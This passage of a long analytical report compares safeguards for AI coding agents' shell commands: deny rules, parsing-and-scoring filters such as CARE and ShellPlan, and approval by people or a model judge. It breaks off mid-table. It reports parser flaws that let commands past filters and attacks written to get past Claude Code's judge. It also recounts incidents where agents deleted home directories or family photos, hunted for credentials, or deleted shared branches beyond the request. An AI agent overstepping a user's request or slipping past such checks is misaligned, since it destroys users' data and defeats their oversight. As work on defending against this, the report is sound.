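| Claude Code sandbox read limit | No | Yes | Yes |
| OpenCode `read` deny rule | Yes | No | No |
| OpenCode `external_directory` deny rule | Yes | If its scanner identifies the folder | No |

In Claude Code, the rule `Read(~/.aws/**)` can block the built-in file tool, and also `cat`, `head` and some other familiar commands when they name a file in that folder. The rule also applies to links elsewhere on the disk that lead there. It doesn't cover a Python script that opens the file, or a search through a whole folder that never names the file. The sandbox covers those cases but not the built-in file tool, so a user who wants to close the folder completely needs both the rule and the sandbox.

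OpenCode has separate rules for reading files and running shell commands. It expands the tilde in a `read` rule but not in a shell rule, so a shell rule containing `~/.aws` covers only commands that contain the path in that form. A user could easily copy the path from one rule to the other and assume the protection was the same.

Codex's prefix rules begin with the name of a program, so none of them can express "any command that mentions `~/.aws`", and they apply only to commands that run outside its sandbox. OpenAI also provides permission profiles, which limit the files that commands run by Codex can read or write. Duke University's *Introduction and Control Model* warned that, as of April 2026, Codex could read almost anything on the computer regardless of its configuration. OpenAI may have fixed this since, but anyone relying on a profile to block reads should test it with a harmless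 file first.

### What a short list does well

Matching text against a few dozen patterns is fast and requires no language model. Claude Code immediately blocks a command that matches a deny rule. According to Anthropic, when Claude Code instead sends a command to a second model for review, the command waits for a reply over the network, and on some accounts the check counts toward the user's bill.

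The answer is also the same every time, whatever the agent has been reading. Instructions in a prompt don't guarantee this, and yurukusa points out that the model can also lose them as the conversation grows. Similarly, Anthropic says its reviewing model respects a user's message such as "don't push", but Claude Code may later drop that message when it shortens a long conversation. For a firm guarantee, Anthropic recommends a deny rule.

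This consistency lasts only as long as the rules stay the same, and users who rely on a product's defaults don't control when those change. In March 2026, OpenCode refused by default to read `.env` files and asked for approval before going outside the project. By July it asked for approval before doing either. By November it still asked before reading `.env` files, but its file tools could read and edit files outside the project without approval, so the default rules no longer protected `~/.aws`. A user who had written their own rule for that folder would not have depended on the defaults.

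A person can also read a rule and see why it stopped a command. Codex lets the author of a rule attach a justification that it may display when it refuses a command, and OpenAI recommends including an alternative the agent can use. This alternative should help with an agent that would otherwise keep trying variations of the blocked command. Rule-writers can list commands that should and should not match, and Codex checks these examples when it loads the rules. A team can review such a list in a few minutes, which is much harder to do with a model's judgement.

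A denylist is useful even alongside an allowlist. An allowlist sends every unfamiliar command to a reviewer, who may be tired or mistaken, but a deny rule blocks the commands it matches even if the reviewer would have approved them. In July 2026, OpenCode, which makes one such system, advised users to prefer a narrow allowlist to patterns meant to identify every dangerous command. That advice is sound, since no list of dangerous commands is complete.

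### The home directory deleted in December 2025

Reddit user u/LovesWorkin reported the best-known accident of this kind on December 8, 2025. The user had asked Claude Code to clean up packages in an old project, and the agent ran `rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/`. The first three items are project folders, but `~/` is the user's entire home directory. The user lost documents, years of projects, and the macOS password store. Docker's *Coding Agent Horror Stories* retells the post, and Docker has a commercial interest in such stories because it sells sandboxes for agents.

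The next day, the programmer Simon Willison published Claude's explanation, in which the model identifies this command in the user's log and describes the last item as accidental. The evidence for the exact command in Willison (2025) is therefore a model's reading of a log. Docker discusses the option to turn off Claude Code's approval requests, but doesn't say whether this user had done so.

Nobody was trying to evade a filter, but only some patterns would have caught this command. An exact rule against `rm -rf ~/` would have missed it, because three other folders come before the tilde. yurukusa's regular expression would have missed it too, because it matches only when the dangerous path comes directly after the options. Rule 2 in Maria's list would have caught it, but would also have triggered a question about every cleanup. A wildcard rule that matches any text between `rm` and the home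 directory would have caught it with far fewer false alarms.

Claude Code's check on critical paths, as Anthropic described it in November 2026, also covers this case, because the home directory is on its list. If the user has turned off the usual approval requests, Claude Code still shows a question in the terminal and refuses the command after two minutes without an answer, though users can disable this too. Anthropic warns that the check can miss commands and doesn't cover programs other than `rm` and `rmdir`. Even so, it is good evidence that a few well-chosen rules are worthwhile, since it protects against a mistake that had already erased a whole disk of someone's files.

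Docker lists similar reports. In one, Claude Code accidentally created a folder named with a tilde and then tried to delete it, but the shell expanded the tilde to the real home directory. A pattern would have stopped this because it checks the command's text, whatever the agent intended. In another, from October 2025, a developer named Mike Wolak reported a deletion that started from the root of his file system, even though he had left approval requests on. According to Docker, Claude Code failed to detect how the command would expand before he approved it. A text rule can't match a path that appears only after expansion.

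In the last case, Nick Davidov asked Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work, to organize his wife's desktop. According to the agent's output, quoted by Futurism, its script ran `rm -rf` on a folder it had wrongly identified as separate and empty. The folder contained years of family photos, which Davidov recovered only because iCloud still had copies. Lists of critical paths don't include photo folders, and a filter that checked only the command to start the script would have found no `rm` to match.

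## The case for parsing a command and scoring its action and path

A pattern list checks the command the agent typed, but the shell rewrites that command before running it. Supporters of a more careful approach want the filter to do part of the shell's work first, by putting the command into a standard form and splitting it into parts, and then to assess what each part does and to which files.

Known failures support the objection to matching raw text. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-66032* (2025), an entry in the vulnerability database of Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes parsing errors that let commands past Claude Code's read-only check until version 1.0.93. In Adversa AI's *GuardFall*, a June 2026 survey of eleven open-source agents, only Continue's command filter held up. It parses a command before evaluating it, although it was weaker in automatic mode and asked for approval more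 often. Ways past an agent's command approval are also common. Li's *ParseGap* (2026) counted 171 security advisories about them published between July 2025 and October 2026, 113 for OpenClaw, an open-source agent, and 58 for ten better-known coding agents.

The Claude Code flaw is also a warning about the proposed remedy. That filter already parsed commands, and it parsed some of them incorrectly.

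### What a parser adds

A parser splits a command into its parts and builds a syntax tree, which records how they fit together. For example, the tree for `cd src && grep TODO notes.txt > todo.txt` contains two commands, the second of which runs only if the first succeeds. The tree also shows that this line writes the output of `grep` to `todo.txt`, although `grep` normally only reads.

The tree also shows how a command uses a path. In the previous section, a text rule blocked Maria's `git commit -m "Explain ~/.aws setup"` because the line contained `~/.aws`. In the tree, that path is part of a quoted argument, the description of the change. In `cat ~/.aws/credentials`, the path is a separate argument, and `cat` will open the file. A filter with this information can allow the first command and block the second.

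Agents often chain several commands on one line, so a rule applied to the whole line can block commands that would pass on their own. *The Compiler May Read It, the Agent May Not* (2026) describes a research group that used path rules to keep a coding agent away from part of its code. Over seven weeks in June and July 2026, the group recorded 64 refusals. In 54 of them, the agent had chained several commands and only one contained a guarded word, but the filter refused the whole line. A parser could identify that command, and the agent could then resend the others. Running the others automatically would be riskier, because a later command may depend on the one the filter removed.

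A parser still can't work out everything the shell will do. *Executable formal semantics for the POSIX shell* (2019), a mathematical description of the standard Unix shell language, treats expansion as part of evaluating each command, redirection and loop, not as a step before the script runs.

Tools that analyze shell scripts without running them have the same limit. *ShellFuzzer* (2024) describes one, ABash, that found real bugs in open-source projects but could miss problems and report false ones. A filter that parses commands is therefore still heuristic. Parsing provides better evidence than matching text patterns, but the filter needs a way to combine that evidence into a decision.

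### How CARE scores a command

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) present one such method in *CARE* (Canonicalization, Attribution, and Resolution Engine), whose appendix gives most of the numbers behind each decision. CARE examines one command at a time and allows it, denies it, or issues a warning that needs a further decision.

CARE receives the command and a few facts about the machine, such as the project folder, the user's home directory and where links between files lead, but not the user's request or the conversation. Hostile text in a README therefore can't change how CARE scores a command, but neither can the fact that Maria asked for the action.

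CARE first canonicalizes the command by removing outer layers that only start another command, tidying quotation marks, and decoding some disguised text. It does this in one pass with fixed limits and never runs any part of the command. It keeps the original words alongside the rewritten ones, so later steps can check both. Liu and colleagues don't claim to recover the full meaning of every command.

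CARE then uses the bashlex parser to build the command's syntax tree and gives the command a structure value between 0 and 1. A simple command gets 0. Sending one program's output to another, which developers do routinely, gets 0.05, and sending it directly to a program that executes it gets 1. If a command matches several patterns, CARE uses the highest value. If bashlex can't parse the command and the text contains a high-risk word, CARE denies it immediately.

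**Action.** CARE looks up the program in a list of about 250 and puts the command into one of nine classes, or into a tenth for unknown programs. These are some of the starting values:

| Class of action | Examples | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | `ls`, `cat`, `grep` | 0.00 |
| Changing local files | `cp`, `mv`, `mkdir` | 0.15 |
| Unknown program | Any program not on the list | 0.35 |
| Using the network | `curl`, `wget`, `rsync` | 0.40 |
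| Raising privileges or changing permissions | `sudo`, `chmod` | 0.75 |
| Destroying data | `mkfs`, `shred` | 1.00 |

Certain options and targets raise the value, up to 1. Seven programs or program groups that can be either harmless or dangerous also have their own checks.

To score the path, CARE finds the file paths in the command, expands `~`, follows links up to a fixed depth, and compares the results with a policy that ranks paths by sensitivity. The score also depends on whether the command reads or writes. Reading an ordinary system file such as `/etc/os-release` scores 0.10, but writing to the same folder scores 0.70. Paths that contain secrets score 0.85 either way, because reading a key is enough to steal it. If the command names several paths, CARE uses the highest score.

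**Pattern.** CARE also has 139 rules for known dangerous patterns. Of these, 92 come from MITRE ATT&CK, a catalog of attackers' techniques, and 31 from GTFOBins, a public catalog of ordinary Unix programs that people can misuse. Liu and colleagues wrote the other 16. Twenty-five of the rules concern credentials. Each rule has a confidence value, which CARE multiplies by 1.00 for a MITRE rule, 0.85 for a GTFOBins rule or 0.60 for one of the 16. The pattern value is the highest result among the matching rules.

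CARE then adds up the four values:

score = 0.3 × action + 0.3 × path + 0.3 × pattern + 0.1 × structure

The heuristic allows a command that scores below 0.15, warns from 0.15 up to 0.35, and denies the command at 0.35 or above. The paper describes the score as a heuristic sum that people can check. It isn't a probability, so a score of 0.30 doesn't mean a command is 30% likely to be dangerous.

The three largest parts of the score can each contribute at most 0.30, and a denial requires 0.35, so a perfect match with a known attack pattern produces only a warning unless something else in the command also looks suspicious. An unknown program contributes 0.105 and a plain download 0.12, so both run without a request for approval if nothing else adds to the score. The three-list model, by contrast, sends an unfamiliar command to a reviewer.

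### What happens to a warning

Three separate rules can turn a warning into a denial without any use of a language model. CARE denies the command if any of these is true:

- A rule from one of the public catalogs matches with a value of at least 0.80.
- The action value is at least 0.70 and the action belongs to a high-risk class, such as destroying data or raising privileges.
- The command writes to a protected path, or reads or writes a secret-bearing path.

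These rules still raise some of the same false alarms as a simple pattern list. Maria's `sudo apt install jq` has an action value of at least 0.75, which alone gives a score of 0.225, enough for a warning. The rule on high-risk actions then denies the command, as her text rule did.

If none of the three rules applies, a model judge decides. It receives the command, its score and the evidence, and must answer with one word, "safe" or "dangerous". It is instructed to answer "dangerous" when unsure.

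Liu and colleagues give two examples where the judge helps. In the first, the command `rsync -avz ./build/ admin@gpu01:/data/` copies a finished program to another server. It gets an action value of 0.40 for using the network and a pattern value of 0.75 for transferring files between machines. These contribute 0.12 and 0.225 to its score, for a total of 0.345, just under the limit for a denial. The judge identifies the command as a routine upload and allows it. In the second, a command that would leave a program behind to start later scores only 0.18 because no path or pattern rule matches it, but the judge denies it.

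### The score for reading AWS keys

We can now calculate the score for `cat ~/.aws/credentials`. CARE's appendix lists `cat` as an example of a reading program and `~/.aws/credentials` as an example of a secret-bearing path.

| Part of the score | Reason | Value | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action | `cat` only reads | 0.00 | 0.3 | 0.000 |
| Path | Secret-bearing path | 0.85 | 0.3 | 0.255 |
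| Pattern | Assumes that no rule matches | 0.00 | 0.3 | 0.000 |
| Structure | Simple command | 0.00 | 0.1 | 0.000 |
| **Total** | | | | **0.255** |

The result is a warning. The pattern value is an assumption, because the appendix gives the number of credential rules but not their wording. If one of those rules did match this command with a value of about 0.32 or more, the total would reach 0.35 and CARE would deny the command immediately.

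The assumption doesn't change the outcome. The command reads a path that holds secrets, so the third rule above turns the warning into a denial, and the command never reaches the model judge. Without that rule, whether an agent may read cloud keys would have depended on a language model's answer.

When Liu and colleagues switched this rule off, the number of commands sent to the judge rose from 23 to 88. The detection rate fell from 75.91% to 70.00%, which means the judge let through 13 dangerous commands that the rule would have stopped. The false-positive rate stayed the same, so in this test, at least, a fixed rule about sensitive paths worked better than asking a model.

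But the protection depends entirely on the list of paths. The whole score of 0.255 comes from the 0.85 for the path, and the rule that denies the command uses the same list. The appendix gives SSH keys and the AWS `credentials` file as examples, so an organization that uses CARE would have to check that its policy also covers `~/.aws/login/cache`, `~/.config/gcloud`, `~/.azure` and `~/.kube/config`. If the policy gave one of these a value of 0 and no pattern matched, `cat` could read it with a total score of 0 and no warning.

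The path rules, like Maria's text rules, match nothing in `aws s3 ls`. If `aws` isn't among CARE's 250 programs and no pattern matches, the command scores 0.105 and runs.

### The main test

Liu and colleagues compared CARE with other filters on 549 commands, 220 dangerous and 329 safe. Of the dangerous commands, 137 came from Atomic Red Team, a public library of small tests that imitate known attacks, and 71 came from RedCode-Exec, a public test of risky behavior by coding agents. The team added 12 well-known attacks. Of the safe commands, 299 came from NL2Bash, a public collection of everyday shell commands with English descriptions, and the team chose the other 30 from ordinary development work.

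These are the main results, with F1 as a percentage:

| Filter | Detection rate | False-positive rate | F1 | Average time per command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of 22 regular expressions | 17.27% | 0.00% | 29.46% | 0.01 ms |
| OpenClaw4Layer, a filter with four layers of rules | 57.27% | 0.30% | 72.62% | 0.02 ms |
| Model judge that reads every command | 67.27% | 11.25% | 73.09% | 45.90 ms |
| Granite Guardian, IBM's content-safety model | 82.27% | 45.90% | 65.58% | 17.25 ms |
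| CARE without its model judge | 75.91% | 1.82% | 84.99% | 0.34 ms |
| CARE | 75.91% | 0.91% | 85.64% | 2.32 ms |

The short list caught 38 of the 220 dangerous commands and blocked no safe ones. CARE caught 167 and blocked 3 safe ones. Granite Guardian caught 181 but also blocked 151 safe ones, so a developer would probably switch it off.

CARE's judge made little difference here. Of the 117 commands that received a warning, the three fixed rules denied 94. The judge denied 20 of the remaining 23 and allowed three, all harmless `rsync` transfers. That cut false alarms from six to three, but a difference that small could easily be chance. The judge also made CARE less protective in a separate test on attacks written by a language model.

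A filter also has to let an agent finish its work. On 300 everyday tasks, the agent solved 57.33% without a filter and 57.00% with CARE, which denied one command. With Granite Guardian, which denied 131 commands, the agent solved only 36.67%. When the agent had up to five turns per task, it solved 65.33% both with CARE and without a filter.

### Where CARE did well and badly

Among the larger groups of dangerous commands, CARE did best on those that involve credentials. An appendix divides the dangerous commands into seven families, and CARE detected 35 of the 38 in the credential family (92.1%). The model judge that reads every command detected 65.8%, and the short list of regular expressions detected 34.2%. CARE's result is encouraging for the protection of cloud keys, but the family covers credentials in general, and the sample is small enough that the 95% confidence interval runs from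 about 79% to 97%. Liu and colleagues also warn that the family labels are approximate.

CARE did worst on commands that reach outside the project folder, detecting 50 of 80. The 30 it missed make up more than half of its 53 misses in the whole test. Developers commonly worry about agents leaving the project folder, and the commands that do so can be hard to tell from normal work on the same computer.

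The paper also measures how much each part of CARE contributes by removing one part at a time. These tests use the version without the model judge, which has an F1 of 84.99%.

| Part removed | Detection rate | False-positive rate | Change in F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action classes | 42.27% | 1.82% | −26.68 points |
| Path sensitivity | 52.73% | 1.52% | −16.95 points |
| Pattern list | 60.91% | 0.30% | −9.50 points |
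| Syntax tree and structure | 73.18% | 1.82% | −1.79 points |

Knowing what a program does and which files it touches helped much more than the 139 patterns, which is the paper's best evidence for scoring actions and paths. The syntax tree itself added little in this test, though Liu and colleagues say it still matters for splitting complicated lines correctly.

These figures probably overstate how much information each part provides. The formula adds the parts, so removing one lowers the score of every command that part had marked as risky. If the authors left the thresholds unchanged, some commands would drop below 0.15 even though the remaining evidence still indicated risk. The structure value could add at most 0.10, so removing it was bound to have a smaller effect.

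Raising the weight of the action to 0.6 and reducing the other weights increased CARE's detection rate to 96.82%, but it also increased the false-positive rate to 23.10%. CARE caught 46 more dangerous commands and stopped 70 more safe ones. This is probably because unknown programs and plain downloads, which normally score 0.105 and 0.12, then scored 0.21 and 0.24 and crossed the threshold for a warning. If so, many of CARE's misses were commands that looked unfamiliar but not clearly dangerous, which a filter can catch only by also flagging many harmless ones.

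### How much weight the comparison can bear

Liu and colleagues built both CARE and the test, which could have helped their tool. Atomic Red Team labels its attacks with MITRE's technique numbers, and two thirds of CARE's patterns come from MITRE's catalog, so the rules and most of the dangerous commands share a source. Liu and colleagues reduced this problem by not letting commands made from the same template appear in both the development and test sets, but they acknowledge that some overlap is possible.

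The paper's own 16 rules deserve particular caution. Removing them lowered F1 by 4.57 points, slightly more than removing all 92 MITRE rules did. They may fill important gaps in the public catalogs, but they may also fit the kinds of commands the authors had in mind when they put the test together.

Some of the other tools in the comparison were also at a disadvantage. Liu and colleagues re-implemented OpenClaw4Layer from a published description and approximated another filter, ClawGuard, because no version that checks shell commands alone was available. IBM, Meta and OpenAI designed their safety models mainly to judge text, not shell commands. Liu and colleagues also chose the 22 regular expressions themselves, so 17.27% is the result for one short list, not a limit on what pattern lists can detect. CARE had more than six times as many patterns and a list of 250 programs, so some of its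 advantage comes from covering more commands. The comparison did not test all 139 patterns on raw text without the rest of CARE, which would have shown how much the parsing and scoring add.

False alarms were also several times more common on harmless commands from sets outside the main test. The evidence therefore supports the method more firmly than the exact numbers. A biased test is unlikely to explain the whole gap between 17% and 76%, but a company shouldn't expect 76% on its own developers' commands.

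### When the filter and the shell disagree

Even a filter that parses commands exactly as designed may approve a command that the shell interprets differently. This can happen with CARE because it passes approved commands to the shell, which parses the text again.

CARE's parser sometimes fails. In a side test with 65 dangerous Bash commands, it couldn't parse 11%, and CARE detected 89% of the commands overall. Liu and colleagues say the commands it couldn't parse were denied and so were not missed. But the two figures add up to 100%, which is what we would expect if those commands were the ones CARE missed.

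Li measured the disagreement in eight widely used agents, including Codex, OpenCode, Continue and Google's Gemini CLI. Li gave each command to the agent's unmodified filter and separately ran it in Bash inside an isolated container, while monitoring software recorded which programs started and which files changed. A filter failed if it allowed a command that then did something the policy prohibited. Li excluded commands that did nothing prohibited when they ran, so that broken attacks couldn't make a filter look better than it was.

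The table shows some results under a policy that permits only reading. It omits Cline, whose check of harmless commands used different settings.

| Agent | Attack commands allowed, of 968 | Misuse of permitted programs allowed, of 55 | Harmless reading commands stopped, of 161 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roo Code | 45.9% | 74.5% | 2.48% |
| Qwen Code | 43.3% | 85.5% | 1.86% |
| OpenCode | 9.3% | 74.5% | 2.48% |
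| Gemini CLI | 4.2% | 74.5% | 3.73% |
| Continue | 2.5% | 16.4% | 11.18% |
| Codex | 2.1% | 70.9% | 22.98% |
| Mistral Vibe | 0.9% | 36.4% | 17.39% |

All of these agents break commands into parts before judging them, but the share of attacks they allowed ranged from under 1% to almost half, so parsing alone does not guarantee protection. The three agents that allowed the fewest attacks also interrupted the most harmless work, which matches Adversa AI's observation that Continue asks for approval often.

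Some failures came from the parser, and better parsers can fix this kind of error. A fault in a parsing library that several agents share caused two of them to miss a second command. Li reported the flaws to the vendors on November 22, 2026, so newer versions may do better.

Better parsing won't stop the 55 cases in the middle column, because the filter and the shell already agreed on which program would run, and the policy permitted it. The harm came from the program's arguments or settings, which made a normally harmless reading tool write a file or start another program. Every filter, including Continue's, allowed some of these cases. To stop them, a filter needs to know in detail what each program's options do, and CARE has such checks for only a few programs.

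Li also tested the eight agents with each of two language models, asking the agents to run selected commands. Prohibited effects occurred in all 16 combinations of agent and model, including 14 in which the user had configured rules to restrict the agent. The failures can therefore have real effects, but these trials don't measure how often an agent would propose such commands in normal work.

### Running exactly what the filter approved

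Li's solution, ShellPlan, translates the command once into a plan that lists each program, its arguments and any files it will write. ShellPlan checks the plan and, if it passes, starts the programs itself. The command text never goes to a shell, which could interpret it differently.

ShellPlan checks commands against a list of permitted options and arguments for 20 common tools, rather than scoring their danger. Anything outside the list goes to a reviewer. This addresses the misuse of permitted programs. An earlier version without these lists allowed 32 of the 55 cases, while the finished version allowed none. The finished version also allowed none of the 4,174 attack commands across Li's six test sets, and its checks took a median of 1.28 milliseconds per task.

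ShellPlan's drawback is that it accepts only part of the shell's language. Six leading models completed all 36 standard development tasks with it, the same as with no filter. Four smaller models completed only 18 of 40 harmless tasks, compared with 33 without it, because they were worse at rewriting commands that ShellPlan had blocked. In recorded sessions from real coding agents, ShellPlan accepted 75.2% of the reading steps in one collection and none in another. Every command in the second collection began by changing folders, which ShellPlan doesn't support. Li suggests support for this would be fairly easy to add.

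As with CARE, the same researcher built the tool and the attack sets. However, the results on recorded sessions are more credible because Li settled the test plan before running it and reported the collection where ShellPlan accepted nothing.

ShellPlan leaves a large gap in protecting cloud credentials because Li's threat model excludes confidentiality. If a permitted program reads a file outside the project, that doesn't count as a failure. ShellPlan can ensure that an approved `cat` only displays a file, but it isn't meant to stop `cat` from displaying `~/.aws/credentials`. CARE has a rule for that case but leaves the final interpretation of the command to the shell. A filter could combine the two approaches by checking ShellPlan's plan for paths that hold secrets, then running that same plan. Neither paper tests this combination, and it would still miss a permitted program that opens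 the credential file when the command doesn't name it.

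## The case for review by a person or a model

Suppose Maria is moving to a new computer and asks her agent to copy her development setup to a backup drive. The agent proposes `cp ~/.aws/credentials /media/backup/aws/`, which is part of the job. A day later she asks the agent to fix a failing test, and it proposes the same command. This time the request gives the agent no reason to copy her cloud credentials, and she would want to stop the command.

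The two commands are identical, so a filter that examines only the command must treat them the same way. CARE, the scoring filter from the previous section, would deny both because `cp` reads a secret-bearing path, while an allow rule for `cp` would let both run. People who favor review argue that whether a command is dangerous often depends on what the user asked for, so a reviewer that has read the request, either the user or a model judge, should decide.

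Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, a post from March 2026, describes examples based on the company's incident log. In one, an agent hit a login error partway through a task and began searching environment variables and configuration files for other tokens. In another, a user asked an agent to clean up old branches, and it issued a command to delete branches on the shared server, although the user may have meant only the local ones. A developer could reasonably request either action in other circumstances, so a rule that always blocked them would also block legitimate work.

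### Approval prompts

An approval prompt lets the person who knows the request best decide, but a busy agent can interrupt them dozens of times a day. After enough interruptions, some people approve prompts without reading them, a habit called approval fatigue.

In March, Anthropic reported that users accept 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), published in August, reports 97%.

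These rates don't prove that people have stopped reading, because most requests are probably harmless, and a careful user can approve almost as many as a careless one. Suppose Maria's agent makes 1,000 requests, 5 of them dangerous. She would approve 99.5% if she read every request and made no mistakes, and 100% if she clicked yes each time without reading.

Anthropic adds that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents and 3% of permission requests. This shows that users are willing to say no, but they often reject a plan because they would prefer a different approach, and few have such preferences about routine steps like listing a folder.

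An experiment in the same post is better evidence. A research company hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts, as we would expect from approval fatigue.

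The testers worked in an environment built for the study, with none of their own files or keys at risk, so developers protecting their own machines may be more careful. Anthropic also paid for the study and sells the alternative it favors. But even if real developers rejected such commands three times as often, they would still approve more than half of them.

### Approvals that the agent remembers

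Users can avoid repeated prompts by telling Claude Code not to ask again, but this can expose passwords. If the agent proposes a database command containing a password and the user chooses "Yes, and don't ask again", Claude Code saves the exact command, including the password, in a settings file in the project folder. If the user later publishes the folder, they may publish the password too.

In November 2026, the security company Apiiro found 104,185 public copies of the settings file in 103,617 GitHub repositories, according to Cybernews' *AI agents are leaking their owners’ secrets on GitHub*. About 2% of the repositories (1,994) had files containing secrets. There were 2,539 secrets in all, including database passwords and a cloud key with administrator's rights. Common secret scanners often miss these secrets because they look for recognizable key formats, and a password in the middle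 of a command can look like an ordinary word.

An earlier scan by the security company Lakera found the same problem in published software. Of about 46,500 packages, 428 contained the settings file, and 33 of those files held working credentials, according to TechTalks' *Claude Code is leaking API keys into public package registries* (2026).

Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, replied to Apiiro that Claude Code tells git to ignore the file when it creates it, so people must have added these copies by hand. Apiiro points out that this instruction is stored in the developer's own git settings, so it isn't copied with the project to another computer, and that it has no effect on a file someone has already committed. According to Cybernews, Claude co-authored the relevant change in 539 of 1,105 repositories with real secrets.

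Apiiro counted only public files, so its figures don't show how many private files contain secrets. Malware on a developer's machine can read those private files too. These files are outside `~/.aws` and the other cloud credential directories, so a filter that protects only those directories won't cover them.

Many users go further and approve whole groups of commands. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written an allow rule for shell commands. It says 5% allow any shell command, and another 43% let an interpreter such as Python run anything, which has nearly the same effect. A quarter of interactive sessions start with approval requests turned off. So for many users, the realistic alternative to a model judge is no review.

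### What auto mode's judge reads

In Claude Code's auto mode, a second model, rather than the user, reviews actions. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), terminal and VS Code sessions on every plan have started in this mode by default since version 2.1.283.

As Anthropic described it in March, Claude Code first applies the user's rules, but ignores any allow rule broad enough to run arbitrary code. It then lets the agent read files and edit the project without review. The judge reviews most other actions, including shell commands that no narrow allow rule covers.

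The post lists file reads among the actions that skip the judge, but lists file operations outside the project among those the judge reviews, so it is unclear whether the judge would review a read of `~/.aws/credentials` through the agent's file tool.

For each action, the judge reads the user's messages and the agent's actions, including the full text of its commands. Claude Code withholds the agent's own explanations, because an agent could write a persuasive excuse, such as a claim that the user had already approved the step. It also withholds the output of tools, because hostile instructions usually arrive in it. If a file tells the agent to send passwords to a website, the judge never reads the file, but it can check the agent's command against the user's messages, which contain no such request. But when an agent cancels a job by its number, the judge can't check whether the number came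 from a search or the agent made it up.

Anthropic also tried giving the judge other combinations of inputs. A judge that also read the explanations and tool output did worse on real cases in which an agent had overstepped. A judge that read only the agent's actions missed the fewest dangerous ones, but it blocked actions that users had plainly asked for. These trials support the view that a reviewer needs to know the request, though the company gives no figures for them.

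The judge has more than 20 default rules about what to block, including a rule against searching credential stores for usable tokens. Standard ways of logging in are exempt. The judge treats anything the agent chose on its own as unauthorized, so a question like "can we fix this?" doesn't count as permission to act. When the judge blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way without working around the block. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the decision goes back to the user.

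### How often the judge is wrong

The judge works in two stages. The first answers only yes or no and has instructions to block when in doubt. If it flags an action, the second reasons about the same material before deciding. The table shows the error rates that Anthropic published in March.

| Test set | Error counted | First stage only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 actions from employees' normal work | Harmless action blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
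| 52 real actions that went beyond the request | Dangerous action allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out | Dangerous action allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes nearly all the false alarms, but it also lets through some dangerous actions that the first stage caught. The complete judge detects 83% of the real cases and about 94% of the artificial ones. With only 52 real cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%.

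In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the judge recognized the danger but misread the user's permission, even though interpreting the user's request is the main reason to use a judge. For example, when a user asked the agent to clean up a proposed code change, the judge took this as consent to overwrite the branch's history on the server. Anthropic says it tried changing the judge's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

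The August post adds that the judge blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89%) in the experiment with paid testers, while the testers blocked 143. The judge blocked 800 that a person had approved, and people blocked only 6 that the judge allowed, so requiring both to approve would have stopped 943, hardly more than the judge alone. Anthropic reports no false alarms for this experiment. The experiment tested one kind of obviously bad command, so the 89% may not apply to subtler cases.

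Apollo Research, an AI safety company, wrote attacks meant to get past the judge. After Anthropic gave the judge more information, such as whether a code repository is public, its miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7%. In a separate set that Anthropic never saw, the improved judge caught about half of the attacks that the earlier version had missed.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded the sessions and found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the difference may partly reflect who uses each mode and for what work. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

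### Telling permitted actions from forbidden ones

*Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can follow changes in permission when the operation stays the same and only the evidence about who authorized it varies. For example, a refund might be allowed while an employee has authority to issue it and forbidden after a manager withdraws that authority. Half of the 160 test cases were permitted and half forbidden, so a model that always gave the same answer would get half of them wrong.

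Two of the eight models and filters tested, Qwen3.5-27B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS Safeguard, judged all 160 operations correctly. Others did badly. Qwen3Guard, which looks for harmful content, allowed 72 of the 80 forbidden operations. A second test used 1,215 requests from public examples of access rules. Qwen3.5-27B judged 99.1% of them correctly, but GPT-OSS Safeguard refused 174 of the 767 permitted requests.

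Good models can therefore follow permissions when the policy and the evidence are written down. Auto mode's judge has to infer permission from what people type to an agent, which is harder and may explain why it still makes so many mistakes about consent.

A second reviewer doesn't necessarily help. Jing and colleagues found that adding Safeguard after Qwen3.5-27B removed one wrong approval but blocked 171 permitted requests. They also asked a smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, for a detailed answer in a fixed format, and it gave no usable decision in 117 to 124 of the 160 cases. The software blocked all of these by default, so a company that counted only blocked actions would have mistaken formatting failures for the model's decisions to block.

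A judge that relies on the user's messages can also give them too much weight. *Ajar* (2026), a study of how much access various defenses leave open to agents, tested auto mode by telling the agent which actions to propose. Auto mode blocked some of the actions when the instruction was in the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before the conversation, but allowed all of them when the same instruction was in the user's message. Allowing them all is correct if the user wrote and understood the message, but a user might paste in instructions from a website without reading them closely.

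### Harm that the command doesn't show

Even a reviewer who knows exactly what the user wants may not know what a command will do. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of `make clean && make`, which deletes old build files and builds the program again. The project's configuration determines what `clean` deletes. For the same request, the same command deletes only the build folder in one project but also deletes the source code in another.

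The Caper system runs a command before seeking approval for it. It saves a copy of the agent's container, runs the command there without network access, and records which files the command changes, which protected files it reads, and which connections it attempts. A model judge then reads a short report of these effects along with the conversation. If the judge approves, the changes stay. Otherwise, Caper restores the saved copy and sends the agent the reason.

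Wu and colleagues compared Caper with other filters on two sets of tasks. The first has 682 ordinary development requests that can each lead to a specific harm. The second has 102 tasks in which a project's own tool secretly deletes or overwrites a file, plus 102 harmless copies with the same request and command. The researchers ran auto mode with an OpenAI model as its judge, so the auto mode results don't measure Anthropic's own judge.

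| Filter | Harm in development tasks | Harm from hidden behavior | Harmless copies blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.7% | 71.6% | Not applicable |
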